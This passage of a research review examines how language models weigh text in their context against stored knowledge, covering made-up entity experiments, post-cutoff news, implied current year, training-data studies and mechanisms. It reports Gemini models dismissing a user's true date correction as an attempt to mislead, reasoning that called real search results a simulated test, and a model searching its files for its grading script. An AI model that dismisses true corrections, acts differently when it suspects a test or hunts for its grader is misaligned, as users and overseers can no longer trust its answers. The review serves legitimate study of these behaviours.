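| Fiction, only statements that are true in the story | 17% | 29% |

After reading about made-up entities, a typical model stopped accepting about half of the true statements it had accepted before, and as many as two thirds of those about word meanings. Well-known fiction had a clearly smaller effect.

The difference was weaker for drugs, possibly because the fictional drugs were obscure too. To check familiarity, Dies and colleagues measured the average probability each model gave to the main names in the statements. For Llama 3.3 70B, fictional city statements scored 0.182 and made-up ones 0.021, a ratio of almost nine. For drugs, the scores were 0.064 and 0.034, a ratio of about two. But the city scores probably overstate the models' familiarity with the fiction, because many of the fictional statements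 mention real places such as Rhode Island or the Pacific.

Because a long list of any kind might change a model's answers, the experiment includes a control list of true statements from the other domains, such as facts about drugs before a question about cities, in the same format and number. Dies and colleagues report that the made-up statements often caused more retractions than the other lists, including this control. In some models, the unrelated true statements may have caused as many retractions, so length and format may account for part of the effect. The ranking of the lists stayed much the same with 20 or 50 statements, and when the baseline was a list of true statements instead of an empty prompt.

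### Why models give up true statements

None of the made-up statements contradicts the statement the model then judges. The location of Norminsk has no bearing on whether Surat is in India, so an ideal reader would keep its answer about Surat whether or not it believed the list. Even if it thought the sentence about Surat came from the same unreliable source, it would still have no reason to retract its answer, because a worthless source doesn't count against a well-supported belief. The retraction rate therefore shows that the made-up text strongly influenced the answers, but not that the models accepted its claims.

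The models may have treated the whole prompt as describing an imaginary world, which would make "neither" a defensible answer about Surat. But Bikini Bottom signals an imaginary world much more clearly than Norminsk, and fiction caused fewer retractions.

Confusion about how to answer seems a better explanation. After 100 meaningless statements presented as true, it is hard to tell what "true" means in the prompt. A model that chose among the three answers at random would stop accepting two thirds of the statements it had accepted before, which is close to the 67% for word meanings. This could be a coincidence, since the 67% is a median over many models. A model choosing at random would also accept a third of the true statements it had originally rejected. But Dies and colleagues found that made-up statements often led to fewer such changes than fiction did, so the models were probably not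 just guessing. They may have become less likely to answer "true" to anything.

Counting "false" and "neither" separately would make the result easier to interpret. A switch to "neither" could be a cautious response to a strange prompt, while a switch to "false" would mean the model now denies something it previously got right. The researchers also restricted the models to the letters a, b and c, and a strange prompt may change which letter a model favours. Asking for a written answer, and asking where Norminsk is, would show whether the models had followed the made-up claims and still got Surat wrong.

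The models gave up some kinds of statements more readily than others. Among the statements they gave up, rare or obscure concepts, such as the plant "nard", were a recurring theme in 15 of the 21 models, technical terms in 12, and ambiguous names, such as Lima, Ohio, in 10. This resembles the earlier finding that stored answers about rare subjects are easier to displace. It is weaker evidence, because Dies and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory and had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, propose labels for the groups.

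They also tested for the effect inside the models, without giving them a list to read. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to separate true statements from the rest using a model's internal activity. They then relabelled the made-up statements as true, retrained the probe, and counted how many real truths it no longer classed as true. An earlier version of the paper, with sixteen models, reported that up to 40% of these classifications flipped for word meanings. In the revised version, the median share of real truths no longer classed as true is below 8% in every domain.

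Across all 21 models, familiarity had no consistent effect in the probe. For cities, relabelling the fictional statements caused more retractions (2.2%) than relabelling the made-up ones (0.8% or 0.9%). For drugs, the made-up statements caused about 3%, but so did random patterns with the same statistics as real activity. The large effect of made-up entities therefore appears when they are in a model's context, and it is doubtful that the model's stored representation of truth is equally fragile.

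### News from after the cutoff

Real events differ from Norminsk because they leave other evidence, and because a model has a good excuse for not knowing about them. How far the excuse holds depends on the date. Suppose that a reader sees a report of a major event it has never heard of, and that the source alone would make the odds 19 to 1 that the event happened. The reader would have heard of 99% of such events before its cutoff, and of none after it. Nobody has heard of an event that somebody made up. If t is the probability that the event falls after the cutoff, then

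odds that the event happened = 19 × (t + (1 − t) × 0.01)

When t is 0.99, the odds that the report is true are 18.8, so the reader's ignorance hardly matters. When t is 0.01, the odds fall to 0.38 and the reader should conclude that the report is probably false, so a mistaken date is enough to make a careful reader reject true news.

Something like this seems to have happened with Gemini 3. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried the model a day before Google released it on 18 November 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025). Its replies gave the year as 2024. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that they repeatedly dismissed his attempts to prove otherwise and suggested that he was trying to mislead the model. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains that the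 training data ran only through 2024 and that the model had no internet connection at first. Once it could search the web, it accepted the date and apologised.

Users had described similar behaviour in the previous generation. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user shared a security camera picture, and the model responded that the year on it was wrong. The user then offered evidence of knowing the future. The model eventually accepted the absurd story that the user was sending it information from 2025, which let it keep its own date of April 2024.

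Another user in the thread got the correct date from the Gemini web app, while the same model in AI Studio, Google's site for developers, gave May 2024. A reply explained that the web app has tools such as search. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user reported that a Gemini coding agent had added references to a website and that every link was dead. The agent explained that it had taken 2026 to be in the future. The ordinary Gemini app supplied current, working links.

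Early in 2026, one user read the reasoning that Gemini 3 Pro displays before its answers. When the user asked who led the US Department of War, the model found accurate news pages, but its reasoning treated their dates and references to a second Trump term as signs of satire or an alternate reality. On a question about the vice-president, the reasoning called the search results simulated and suggested that somebody was testing how the model handled information from the future. It cited the February 2026 date in its prompt as support.

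The final answers were nearly always reasonable. They would count as full trust in the search results if measured by adoption rate, even though the model had judged those results to be probably not real in its reasoning. This mismatch could matter more when a model has to act on the news than when it only reports it, because a model that treats a situation as a game may act differently.

These reports are anecdotes about one family of models. People share such exchanges because they are strange, and nobody in these accounts counted how often the model accepted the date without trouble. Other systems may behave similarly. Storyboard18 mentions that people replied to Karpathy with their own attempts to convince language models of facts such as who certain political leaders were.

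More controlled evidence suggests that facts from after a model's cutoff aren't always a problem. The multilingual Wikipedia experiment used only such facts, and GPT-5.5 almost always extracted the answer when only one article contained it. But these were mostly small facts that didn't conflict with the model's assumptions about the present, and the prompt included an instruction to answer from the articles. A fair test of the Gemini behaviour would need news that is surprising to a model that assumes an old date.

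### The year a model assumes

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, studied the date itself in small and medium-sized open models. They measured it in two ways. One was to ask for the current year in ten different wordings and average the answers.

The other method used verb tense. A model that continues "In 1960 there" with "was" is treating 1960 as past. For each year in a range, the researchers compared the probability of "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will". They took the first year for which the present and future forms were more probable as the model's implied current year. Across 13 models that had only pre-training, the implied year was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training data.

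A model can learn these two years at different stages. At the end of pre-training, the tense-based year of OLMo 2 1B was already 2023, the right year for its data. Its stated year then averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years between wordings. After the first stage of post-training, on example conversations, the stated year was 2023 for every wording. When the researchers repeated that stage without the examples that contained years, the stated year was 2021. When they instead added 200 to every year in the examples, the stated year moved to 2223, but the tense-based year was 2022.

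They then tried to change the year with a system prompt, text that a developer places before the conversation. The prompt gave the current year as any year from 1900 to 2250. After training on prompts of this kind, OLMo 2 1B stated the given year in 94.6% of cases, but its tense-based year matched in only 1.7%. For example, when the prompt gave the year as 1988, the model answered 1988 to a direct question but still used the past tense for years up to 2021. Its tense-based year always stayed between 2019 and 2030.

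Both figures come from one small model with special training. Without that training, the model stated the given year in 50.7% of cases and used the matching tense in 1.4%. Results for other post-trained models vary widely.

| Model | Stated year matched | Tense-based year matched |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
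| Qwen3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

No model matched the given year reliably on both measures. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3.5 2B, the tense-based year matched it more often than the stated year did, and in the largest Qwen model the tense-based year matched more than half the time. Only exact matches count, so a model that missed by one year is counted as a failure.

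In many of these models, an injected claim can decide the answer to one question but barely affect the answer to another that depends on the same fact. An experimenter who asked only for the year would conclude that Qwen3.5 9B gives the prompt full weight. This could help explain why a model given the correct date can still treat news from that date as future events. van Adrichem and colleagues did not test how models handle news, so this link is an inference. The explanation also does not fit the Gemini 3 case exactly, because Karpathy could not change even the year the model stated. However, he supplied the date as a user, while the study put it in the system prompt.

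A model also needs to know when its training data ends before it can judge whether its ignorance of an event is suspicious. Models are bad at reporting this date. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for the dates at which the quality of the answers dropped. Grok 4's answers worsened around the end of 2024, close to the cutoff its developer states, but the model gave its cutoff as November 2023. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave September 2021, two years before its answers worsened.

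Placing the cutoff too early should do little harm if the model has today's date, since it will then allow for more events being missing from its training data. It could do harm if the model infers today's date from its cutoff, and Gemini may do something like this. Pęzik and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers got worse for March and June 2024, and the forum users reported that Gemini 2.5 took the current date to be April or May of that year.

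The benchmark shows that some models can treat recent events as beyond their knowledge. The prompt invited them to answer "I don't know", and after the last drop in quality Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer 99% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95%, and GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32%. Because the benchmark contains no injected text, it doesn't measure whether a model would trust someone else's report of these events.

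### Why a model might take news for fiction or a test

One explanation is that models learn what date to expect. In text from before 2025, a passage that describes the events of 2026 in the past tense is almost certainly fiction, a forecast or a mistake. A model trained to predict such text could easily associate later dates with invention. The study of verb tense supports this explanation to the extent that it shows how firmly pre-training can fix the year a model assumes. But every model has a training cutoff, so all of them should show some of the same behaviour. If Gemini really is more prone to it than its competitors, something later in training must cause the difference.

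Post-training on artificial scenarios is one possible explanation. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task, and many of the tasks take place in constructed settings with invented documents. A prompt with an unexpected date may resemble them. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a model that reasoned about what an evaluation rewards and regularly searched its files for the script that would grade it. The speaker says this is probably due to reinforcement learning. Such training would explain why Gemini's reasoning mentions tests and simulations, which a wrong date alone does not explain. However, the talk's examples concern graders rather than news, and the explanation doesn't account for the year 2024.

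Some users suspect that a model trained too heavily to resist false claims and instructions planted by users and web pages might treat an honest correction as an attack. This fits the accusations against Karpathy and the fact that search convinced the model when he could not. But search also provided more reports from independent sources, which should persuade an ideal reader even without any special suspicion of users. And the reasoning from early 2026 shows suspicion of the search results as well.

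These causes could easily work together. A wrong assumption about the date makes true news look improbable, and later training may make the model most likely to explain that news as a test or a trick. Developers who keep copies of a model from each stage of training could separate the causes by giving every copy the same news stories. If the expectation about the date is responsible, a copy with only pre-training should already continue the stories as fiction. If artificial scenarios are responsible, talk of tests should increase during reinforcement learning. If training against deception is responsible, the model should doubt a story more when a user supplies it than when a search tool does.

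The idea that everything is a test is also unusually hard to correct with evidence. Suppose a model assigns a 10% probability to its search results being simulated. Ten more news pages that agree with one another would not lower that probability, because a competent simulation would include them too. Only something that a simulation would probably get wrong, or could not have prepared in advance, would lower it. More retrieved text may therefore correct a model's answer about who holds an office without reducing its doubts about the setting, as in the reasoning from early 2026.

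## How training data teaches a model when to follow its context

Most of the experiments described so far tested finished models. They can show that a model gives injected text more weight in some cases than in others, but not which part of its training caused the difference. To find out, researchers have to train several models on data that differs in one respect and compare the results. That would be very expensive with a large commercial model, so nearly all of this evidence comes from small models, and much of it from artificial data.

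### Clustered items and rare items

During pre-training, language models learn to look up answers in their context without developers programming this ability. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) looked for the properties of the training data that produce it.

Researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on pictures instead of words. Each training sequence showed eight handwritten characters from various alphabets, each followed by a number that served as its label, and then a ninth character whose label the model had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise the labels in its weights. When the ninth character also appeared among the first eight, the model could instead copy its label from the context.

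Two tests distinguished these strategies. In one, the model had to label characters that were missing from the training data but had new labels in the context, so memorised labels were no help. In the other, it had to label a trained character that did not appear in the context, so there was no label to copy.

The first property they varied was burstiness, the tendency of items to appear in clusters. The name "Koror" is rare in English, but an article about Palau may use it ten times. In a bursty training sequence, the character the model had to label appeared three times among the first eight. A second character also appeared three times, so that the model couldn't just give the most common label. Models trained on more bursty sequences became better at using the context and worse at recalling labels from their weights.

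Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800, had the same effect. When there are thousands of characters, each one appears rarely and memorising them all takes a long time, while copying works immediately for any character. Context learning also grew stronger when a character had several possible labels but kept the same one throughout a sequence. Words with several meanings behave similarly. For example, a text about the country of Georgia rarely switches to the American state.

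In these experiments a model learned one strategy at the expense of the other. Large language models plainly have both, and Chan and colleagues suspected that the uneven frequency of words was responsible. Word frequencies roughly follow a Zipf distribution, in which the item of rank x appears with probability

P(x) ∝ 1/x^α

When α is 0, all items are equally common. When α is 1, the second most common item appears half as often as the first, and the tenth appears a tenth as often as the first. With 12,800 characters and an α of 1, the ten most common characters make up about 29% of all appearances, and the rarest makes up about one in 128,000.

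With an α of 0, the model learned from the context but memorised nothing. As α rose, it memorised the common characters and gradually lost its ability to use the context. At an α of 1, which is close to the value for many natural languages, it both memorised common characters and used the context well. It did not memorise the rare characters at any value of α. This fits the idea that common items are worth memorising, while a long tail of rare ones keeps copying from the context useful. Chan and colleagues warn, however, that the best value of α may depend on training details.

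The data alone was not sufficient. Two older kinds of network, matched for size, never learned from the context when trained on the same sequences.

These experiments explain why a model can use its context, but they do not measure what it does when the context contradicts its training. In one variation, the context gave *trained* characters new labels, and the models did about as well as with unfamiliar characters. But the scoring compared only the two new labels, so preferring the old label did not lower a model's score.

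### Why copying can fade

Some of these models first learned to use the context, then partly lost the ability as training went on. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced this in a network with only two layers. Each sequence contained two labelled characters and a third for the network to label. The third was always the same character as one of the first two, though usually in different handwriting.

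Their most useful test swapped two labels in the context so that the context contradicted training. If training had paired one character with label 24 and another with 25, the context paired the first with 25 and the second with 24. Early in training, the network gave the label from the context. Between about 3 million and 20 million sequences, it shifted to the label from training, which it eventually gave every time. Even then, it gave a character's trained label reliably only if that label appeared somewhere in the sequence.

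A small mathematical model reproduces this rise and fall. In simplified form, the quantity that training reduces is

loss = (copying error + μ) × (recall error) + λ × (overlap)

where the last term penalises using both strategies at full strength. If μ is 0, perfect copying brings the product to zero, and training has no reason to change anything. If μ is 0.1, perfect copying still leaves a loss of one tenth of the recall error. Training then goes on improving recall, which develops more slowly, and the penalty for overlap eventually pushes copying out.

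Here μ stands for a lasting disadvantage of copying. In the experiment, the network had to match two different drawings of a character to copy its label, while each character's trained label never changed. When Singh and colleagues made the drawing in the context identical to the one in the question, copying no longer faded. The same change preserved copying in a 12-layer network.

Copying emerges partly because it shares machinery with the strategy of relying on trained labels. The small network learned very slowly on data that only copying could solve, but it learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer of a network that had already switched to relying on trained labels. However, a network that had fully learned to rely on trained labels did not develop copying later, even on data that would have allowed it. The order in which a model is trained on different kinds of data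 can therefore affect how much it uses its context.

### Fifty thousand invented people

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge in Language Models*, applied the same approach to text and to conflicts between facts. They invented people and gave each a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university and major. They wrote these facts up in short paragraphs, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on the paragraphs about 50,000 of the people, and kept another 50,000 people out of training.

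During training, the researchers repeatedly measured three things. Recall was the share of facts about people in the training data that the model completed correctly with no context. Use of context was the share it completed correctly for new people, when the prompt contained a paragraph about the person and paragraphs about two others. To measure preference under conflict, the researchers described a person from the training data in the prompt but replaced the facts with random alternatives, then counted how often the model gave the stored answer and how often it gave the injected one. Training paragraphs, context paragraphs and test sentences were worded differently, so the model could not succeed by continuing a memorised sentence.

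They then changed the training text step by step.

| Training text | Recall | Use of context for new people | Preference under conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph per person | Develops | Does not develop | Stored answer |
| Two paragraphs per person | Develops | Develops first | Injected answer |
| Two paragraphs, 1% errors | Develops | Develops, then falls to 31.5% | Moves from injected to stored |
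| Two paragraphs, 1% errors, Zipf distribution | Strong for common people, weak for rare ones | 84.0% at the end | Stored for common people, injected for rare ones |

### Repetition teaches copying

The first two rows follow from next-token prediction. When each fact appears only once in a document, nothing earlier in the document reveals it. The model can get better at predicting which of 200 cities a person was born in only by storing the answer in its weights. Copying from earlier text would never help, so the model doesn't learn to do it, and its apparent preference for stored answers is just an inability to use the context.

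In the second version, each document contained two differently worded paragraphs about each of three people, in random order. The model still had to recall a person's birth city the first time it appeared, but could copy it the second time. Because each document covered three people, the model had to find the right person's city, not just the last one mentioned. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model learned to use context first because a single copying rule works for everybody, while recall involves 200,000 separate facts.

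By the end of training, this model gave the correct answers about its people an average probability of 0.998 at the last token, but it still consistently adopted the injected answer in a conflict. In its training text, an earlier mention always agreed with the later one, so copying was never wrong, and whenever memory and context disagreed, the error was in memory. The model therefore had no data from which to learn that a firm stored answer could be more reliable than the context.

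### Errors make copying less reliable

In the next version, Kim and colleagues replaced 1% of the facts in the earlier paragraph with random alternatives and left the later paragraph correct, so copying failed 1% of the time. The model still followed the context early in training, but shifted to using its stored answers as its recall became reliable.

The ideal reader from the first section would make the same change. Suppose the stored answer is correct with probability p, the earlier paragraph is wrong with probability e, and all wrong answers are equally likely. Then

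odds for the injected answer = ((1 − e)/e) × ((1 − p)/p)

With e at 1%, this is 99 × (1 − p)/p. The reader should copy the injected answer when p is below 0.99 and use the stored answer when p is above 0.99. In the model trained with 1% errors, the average probability of the correct stored answer reached 0.997, so the odds for the injected answer were only 0.3. Without errors, e is zero, and the odds favour the context however certain the stored answer is. The formula describes the best possible predictor, which training only approximates, but it shows why so few errors were enough.

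Documents that contradict themselves teach a model to check the context against what it has stored. For example, a page might have a mistyped date in one paragraph and the right date in the next. A document that is false but consistent, such as a hoax or a novel set in an alternative history, teaches the model to copy from the context, just as a correct encyclopedia article does. If a document calls London the capital of Poland in every paragraph, the best prediction for the next mention is "London".

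The errors also made the model worse at using context about new people. By the end of training, it used the context correctly for only 31.5% of facts about them. The figure was 16.8% with 5% errors and 14.1% with 10%. An ideal reader with no stored answer about a person would still copy from a source that is wrong one time in ten.

The training data explains the failure. All 50,000 people appeared equally often, so late in training the model had memorized them all and copying hardly improved its predictions. The text never introduced anyone new, so losing the ability to copy did not make its predictions worse. Kim and colleagues suggest that the ability fades through disuse, helped by weight decay, a common setting that steadily shrinks a model's weights. They also tracked which words the model drew on when it answered, and found that these shifted over time from the fact in the context to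 the person's name in the question, even when the name had not appeared in training.

### Rare people keep copying useful

The last step made some people appear much more often than others, following a Zipf distribution with an α of 1. Among 50,000 people, the most common 5% account for about 74% of all appearances, and the rarest 5% for less than half a percent. The model could not learn the rare people well, so copying continued to improve its predictions throughout training.

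Use of context for new people recovered to 84.0% with 1% errors, but only to 63.9% with 5% errors and 57.4% with 10%.

The model's preference also came to depend on how common a person was. In conflicts about the most common 5% of people, it moved towards its stored answers as training progressed, but for the rarest 5% it preferred the injected answers throughout training. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern for countries in Pythia. Sometimes the model could correctly recall a fact about a rare person but still gave the injected answer when the two conflicted. This is not necessarily a mistake, because a reader who is 80% sure of an answer should still defer to a source that is right 99% of the time.

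The uneven distribution alone did not produce this pattern. The model's preference for its stored answers rose with its confidence when errors were present, but without errors it rarely preferred them, however confident it was.

The balance was easy to upset. With an α of 0.5, the model used context less as training went on, and with an α of 2, which gives most of the appearances to a handful of people, it never developed recall. Raising the number of people to 100,000 or 200,000 in the version without errors also prevented recall, presumably because each person appeared less often. Kim and colleagues conclude that repetition, inconsistency and an uneven distribution must occur together. Their experiments support this for their network and amount of training, but the levels required would probably differ elsewhere.

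### The same sequence in Pythia and OLMo

To see whether real models develop in the same order, Kim and colleagues tested Pythia and OLMo, whose developers published copies from many stages of pre-training. The tests used real countries and capitals to measure recall and conflicts, and 100 invented pairs to measure the use of context.

Pythia-6.9B learned to use context before it could reliably recall the capitals. It favoured injected answers at first and stored ones later, though it stayed good at using context about invented countries. Smaller Pythia models, down to 70 million parameters, also favoured the context at first and then shifted away from it, and larger models ended with a stronger preference for stored answers. OLMo-7B developed in a similar order. By the end of pre-training, Pythia-6.9B gave the stored capital in 87% of conflicts and the injected one in 5%, compared with 55%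 and 39% for OLMo-7B.

This agreement supports the account but doesn't test the proposed cause, because nobody varied the amount of repetition or contradiction in these models' training text. Singh and colleagues' network shifted similarly from copying to recalling trained labels, even though its data had no errors. Variation in handwriting made copying slightly less accurate than recall, which was enough to cause the shift. Contradictions in web text are one plausible reason for the shift in Pythia, but anything else that makes copying unreliable, such as two people with the same name, could contribute. A direct test would be to remove self-contradictory documents from an open corpus and retrain Pythia on the rest.

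### Longer training windows

During training, a model can copy only from text in its context, and developers choose how long that context is. For example, a biography might mention someone's birthplace on page 2 and again on page 90. A model that trains on a hundred pages at a time can copy the birthplace from the first mention, while one that trains on a few pages at a time has to predict it from stored knowledge.

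Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, propose that longer windows therefore weaken the incentive to store facts. They state one part of this as a theorem. Let I(k) be the least information about a task that the weights must hold to keep the error below a given level, when the model sees k tokens of context. For a longer window m,

I(m) ≤ I(k)

The model with the longer window can always ignore the extra text and act like the model with the shorter one, so it never needs to store more in its weights. This proves only that the weights *can* hold less. Experiments are needed to determine whether training leads to that result.

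Researchers trained models of 20 million to 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens from long books, changing only the context window length. Scores on general language tests and on multiple-choice questions without supporting text peaked at a window of about 2,048 tokens and declined at longer ones. Prediction of ordinary text was best at about 8,192 tokens.

These results are consistent with the proposal, but they do not measure trust, because none of the tests included a conflict. Part of the decline may also come from the tests. Uzunoglu and colleagues found some evidence that the best window depends on the length of the test items, so a model trained on very long passages may be less suited to short questions. The window length also stayed fixed throughout training in this experiment, whereas developers can start with short windows and lengthen them later.

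Their fine-tuning experiment is more informative about reliance. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Each question came with eight documents, and none, four or all eight were from the relevant field. The number of documents never changed, so the amount of text alone could not explain the results.

Models trained with more relevant documents did better when the test documents supported the right answer. They did worse with no documents, and misleading documents lowered their accuracy further. Training with helpful documents therefore made the models more dependent on documents in general. This fits the clean version of the invented biographies, in which a model trained on context that was never wrong always followed it.

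More context does not always have this effect. In a separate experiment, small models learned artificial tasks from growing numbers of worked examples. Their reliance on the examples increased for bit-flipping and string-manipulation tasks, stayed the same for single-digit arithmetic, and hardly changed for a simple cipher. Uzunoglu and colleagues suggest that reliance grows only where the network can learn to use the examples more easily than it can learn the rule. As evidence, they report that the adjustments made during training became smaller only in the bit-flipping and string tasks.

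### What instruction tuning changes

Instruction tuning is the part of post-training that trains a model on instructions paired with good responses. Kim and colleagues instruction-tuned Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B on Tulu, a public dataset, and repeated the test on capitals. The share of stored answers fell from 87% to 18% for Pythia and from 55% to 21% for OLMo.

Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Rewired or Gated?*, which compared three recent small models with their instruction-tuned versions, using false claims about sports, languages, headquarters and capitals. They presented each claim either as a single sentence or in a short passage with invented supporting details. The table gives the share of injected answers in both studies.

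| Model | Form of the false claim | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | Altered capital | 5.3% | 77.7% |
| OLMo-7B | Altered capital | 38.9% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Single sentence | 67.5% | 26.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Passage | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Single sentence | 64.5% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Passage | 100.0% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Single sentence | 87.0% | 36.9% |
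| Gemma 3 4B | Passage | 99.7% | 99.2% |

The tuned versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma adopted far fewer bare assertions, but they followed passages almost as readily as before. Pandere and colleagues consider it appropriate for a model to reject unsupported falsehoods, but their prompts contained only false claims, so the results do not show whether the tuned models would also reject a brief *true* correction.

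"Instruction tuning" means different things in the two studies. Kim and colleagues added one public dataset to two older models, while the companies behind Llama, Qwen and Gemma post-trained theirs in several stages on mostly unpublished data. The starting points also differ, because Pythia adopted so few false capitals before tuning that its rate could hardly fall, while the other three models began at 65% or more when given the same kind of brief claim. In a study of 31 models, Fouilhé and colleagues found that post-training lowered the share of stored answers by an average of 12.7 points in Qwen3 and raised it by 20.9 in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3.

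How long tuning lasts may also matter. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that reliance on context first rises during instruction tuning, then falls as tuning continues. They saw this in Llama, Mistral and Pythia models and with several datasets, including Tulu. Comparing a model before and after tuning could therefore show an increase or a decrease, depending on how long it was tuned.

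Goyal and colleagues trace the fall to training examples in which the context agrees with what the model already knows. If the prompt says that Warsaw is the capital of Poland and then asks for the capital, the model can answer from the text or from memory, and the training signal is the same either way. Examples with unfamiliar facts require the model to use the text. These examples probably account for most of the learning at first, because the model gets them wrong more often. Once it handles them well, most of what remains to be learned may come from examples it can answer from memory.

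*On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) found that tuned models can become worse at extracting information from text that a user supplies. Few of the instructions in the three tuning datasets they examined depended on such text, and Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn from this to give the user's words less weight. When the training examples that did depend on supplied text carried a special marker, the tuned models focused more on such text whenever the marker was present. Conversely, *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues) reports that models tuned on examples with supporting text relied more on the text and less on stored knowledge.

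Kim and colleagues confirmed that the content of the tuning data can cause such shifts. When they took a model pre-trained on text with 1% errors and tuned it on error-free text, its preference for stored answers fell. A model pre-trained without errors began to prefer its stored answers, when it was confident in them, after tuning on text with 1%, 5% or 10% errors, and the preference was stronger at higher error rates. Tuning covered only 1,000 people and took 500 steps, compared with 50,000 people and 16,000 steps for pre-training.

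### From small models to large ones

The biography experiments show that ordinary next-token prediction can produce preferences that depend on how well a model knows a subject, without any instruction to weigh sources. It is less clear how much this explains the behaviour of today's largest models, because the network Kim and colleagues used has only about 25 million parameters in its layers and trained in a few hours on a single processor.

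The artificial text also leaves out two of the three kinds of familiarity. Any birth city was equally likely for any person, so the experiments cannot show how a model learns to discount an implausible claim. Every document used the same set of sentence patterns and had the same error rate, so the model could not learn that some kinds of text are more reliable than others.

Researchers could extend the experiment slightly to test the second point, writing half of the documents in one style with 0.1% errors and the other half in another style with 10%. For a stored answer with a probability of 0.95, the formula above gives odds of about 53 for a claim in the reliable style and 0.5 for the same claim in the unreliable style. A model that had learned the difference would adopt the claim in the first case and reject it in the second. Researchers could then make the reliable style much rarer than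 the unreliable one to see whether the model follows reliability or familiarity.

Evidence from larger models only partly fits the account. The largest Qwen3 models showed no frequency effect and usually gave up capitals they had probably learned well, whereas the account predicts they would keep them. This may be because their training text contained few contradictions, but Alibaba has not published that text. Jeripity Venkata gave commercial models a single false sentence and also found that the subject's fame made little difference, except in Llama 4 Maverick.

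Kim and colleagues warn developers, who usually filter their training text, that removing duplicates and balancing the data too aggressively could weaken a model's ability to use both memory and context. This is plausible for balancing, which makes frequencies more even. It is less clear for removing duplicates, which usually means deleting copies of whole documents or passages, whereas the biographies depended on differently worded restatements within one document.

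On a given prompt, post-training can override the preferences from pre-training, as the reversal in Pythia shows. But there are signs that the earlier preferences persist. In most of the commercial models, popularity did make a clear difference once the conversation included the model's own earlier answer. In OLMo 2 1B, altering the post-training data changed the year the model stated but hardly affected the year implied by its verb tenses. And the tuned models that rejected bare assertions still followed most of the supporting passages.

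To measure how much of a model's earlier preferences survive post-training, researchers could tune copies of one pre-trained model on different mixtures of examples, some with context that agrees with its stored answers and some with context that contradicts them. They would test each copy at several points during tuning, on common and rare subjects, with bare sentences and full passages as context. If post-training only raises or lowers the overall weight of the context, every copy should still accept false claims about common subjects less often than false claims about rare ones, as long as the acceptance rates aren't close to 0% or 100%. If post-training replaces the earlier preferences, that difference should disappear.

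## How the network settles a conflict between memory and context

Training experiments show which data makes a model more likely to give its stored answer or the one in the context, but not how the network produces one answer instead of the other on a particular prompt. To find that out, researchers record the numbers the network computes between input and output, change some of them, and check whether the answer changes. This requires access to a model's internals, so outside researchers have mostly used open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

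### One prompt, layer by layer

Given the earlier prompt "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", a transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through its layers, 24 of them in Pythia-1.4B. Each layer adds numbers to every list, and the running total at a given position is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model uses the residual stream at the final position to score every token in its vocabulary, and the scores determine each token's probability of coming next.

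Attention heads and feed-forward layers do the adding. An attention head takes information from earlier positions and writes it to a later one. Pythia-1.4B has 16 heads in each layer. A feed-forward layer works on one position at a time, and earlier research suggests that these layers store much of what a model learned in training.

The model first has to identify the subject. Names often span several tokens, and attention heads in the early layers combine them at the name's last token. Feed-forward layers add associated facts there, and later heads move the requested fact to the final position. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, confirmed the roles of the early and late heads in Google's Gemma 2 models.

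*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes an attention head that carries a country's name to the final position and helps convert it into the country's capital. The head's weights produce some capitals even from a country's raw token, which no other layer has processed. A head in the next layer is active in many tasks, including ones that a model can solve only from the context, and seems to amplify whichever answer already has the highest score.

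Meanwhile, other heads copy "London" from the first sentence to the final position, so both cities can be present in the residual stream at once. Because every component adds to the same total, the margin between the two answers is approximately a sum:

score(Warsaw) − score(London) = Σ (a component's contribution to Warsaw − its contribution to London)

A margin of 1 makes "Warsaw" about 2.7 times as probable as "London", since e¹ ≈ 2.7.

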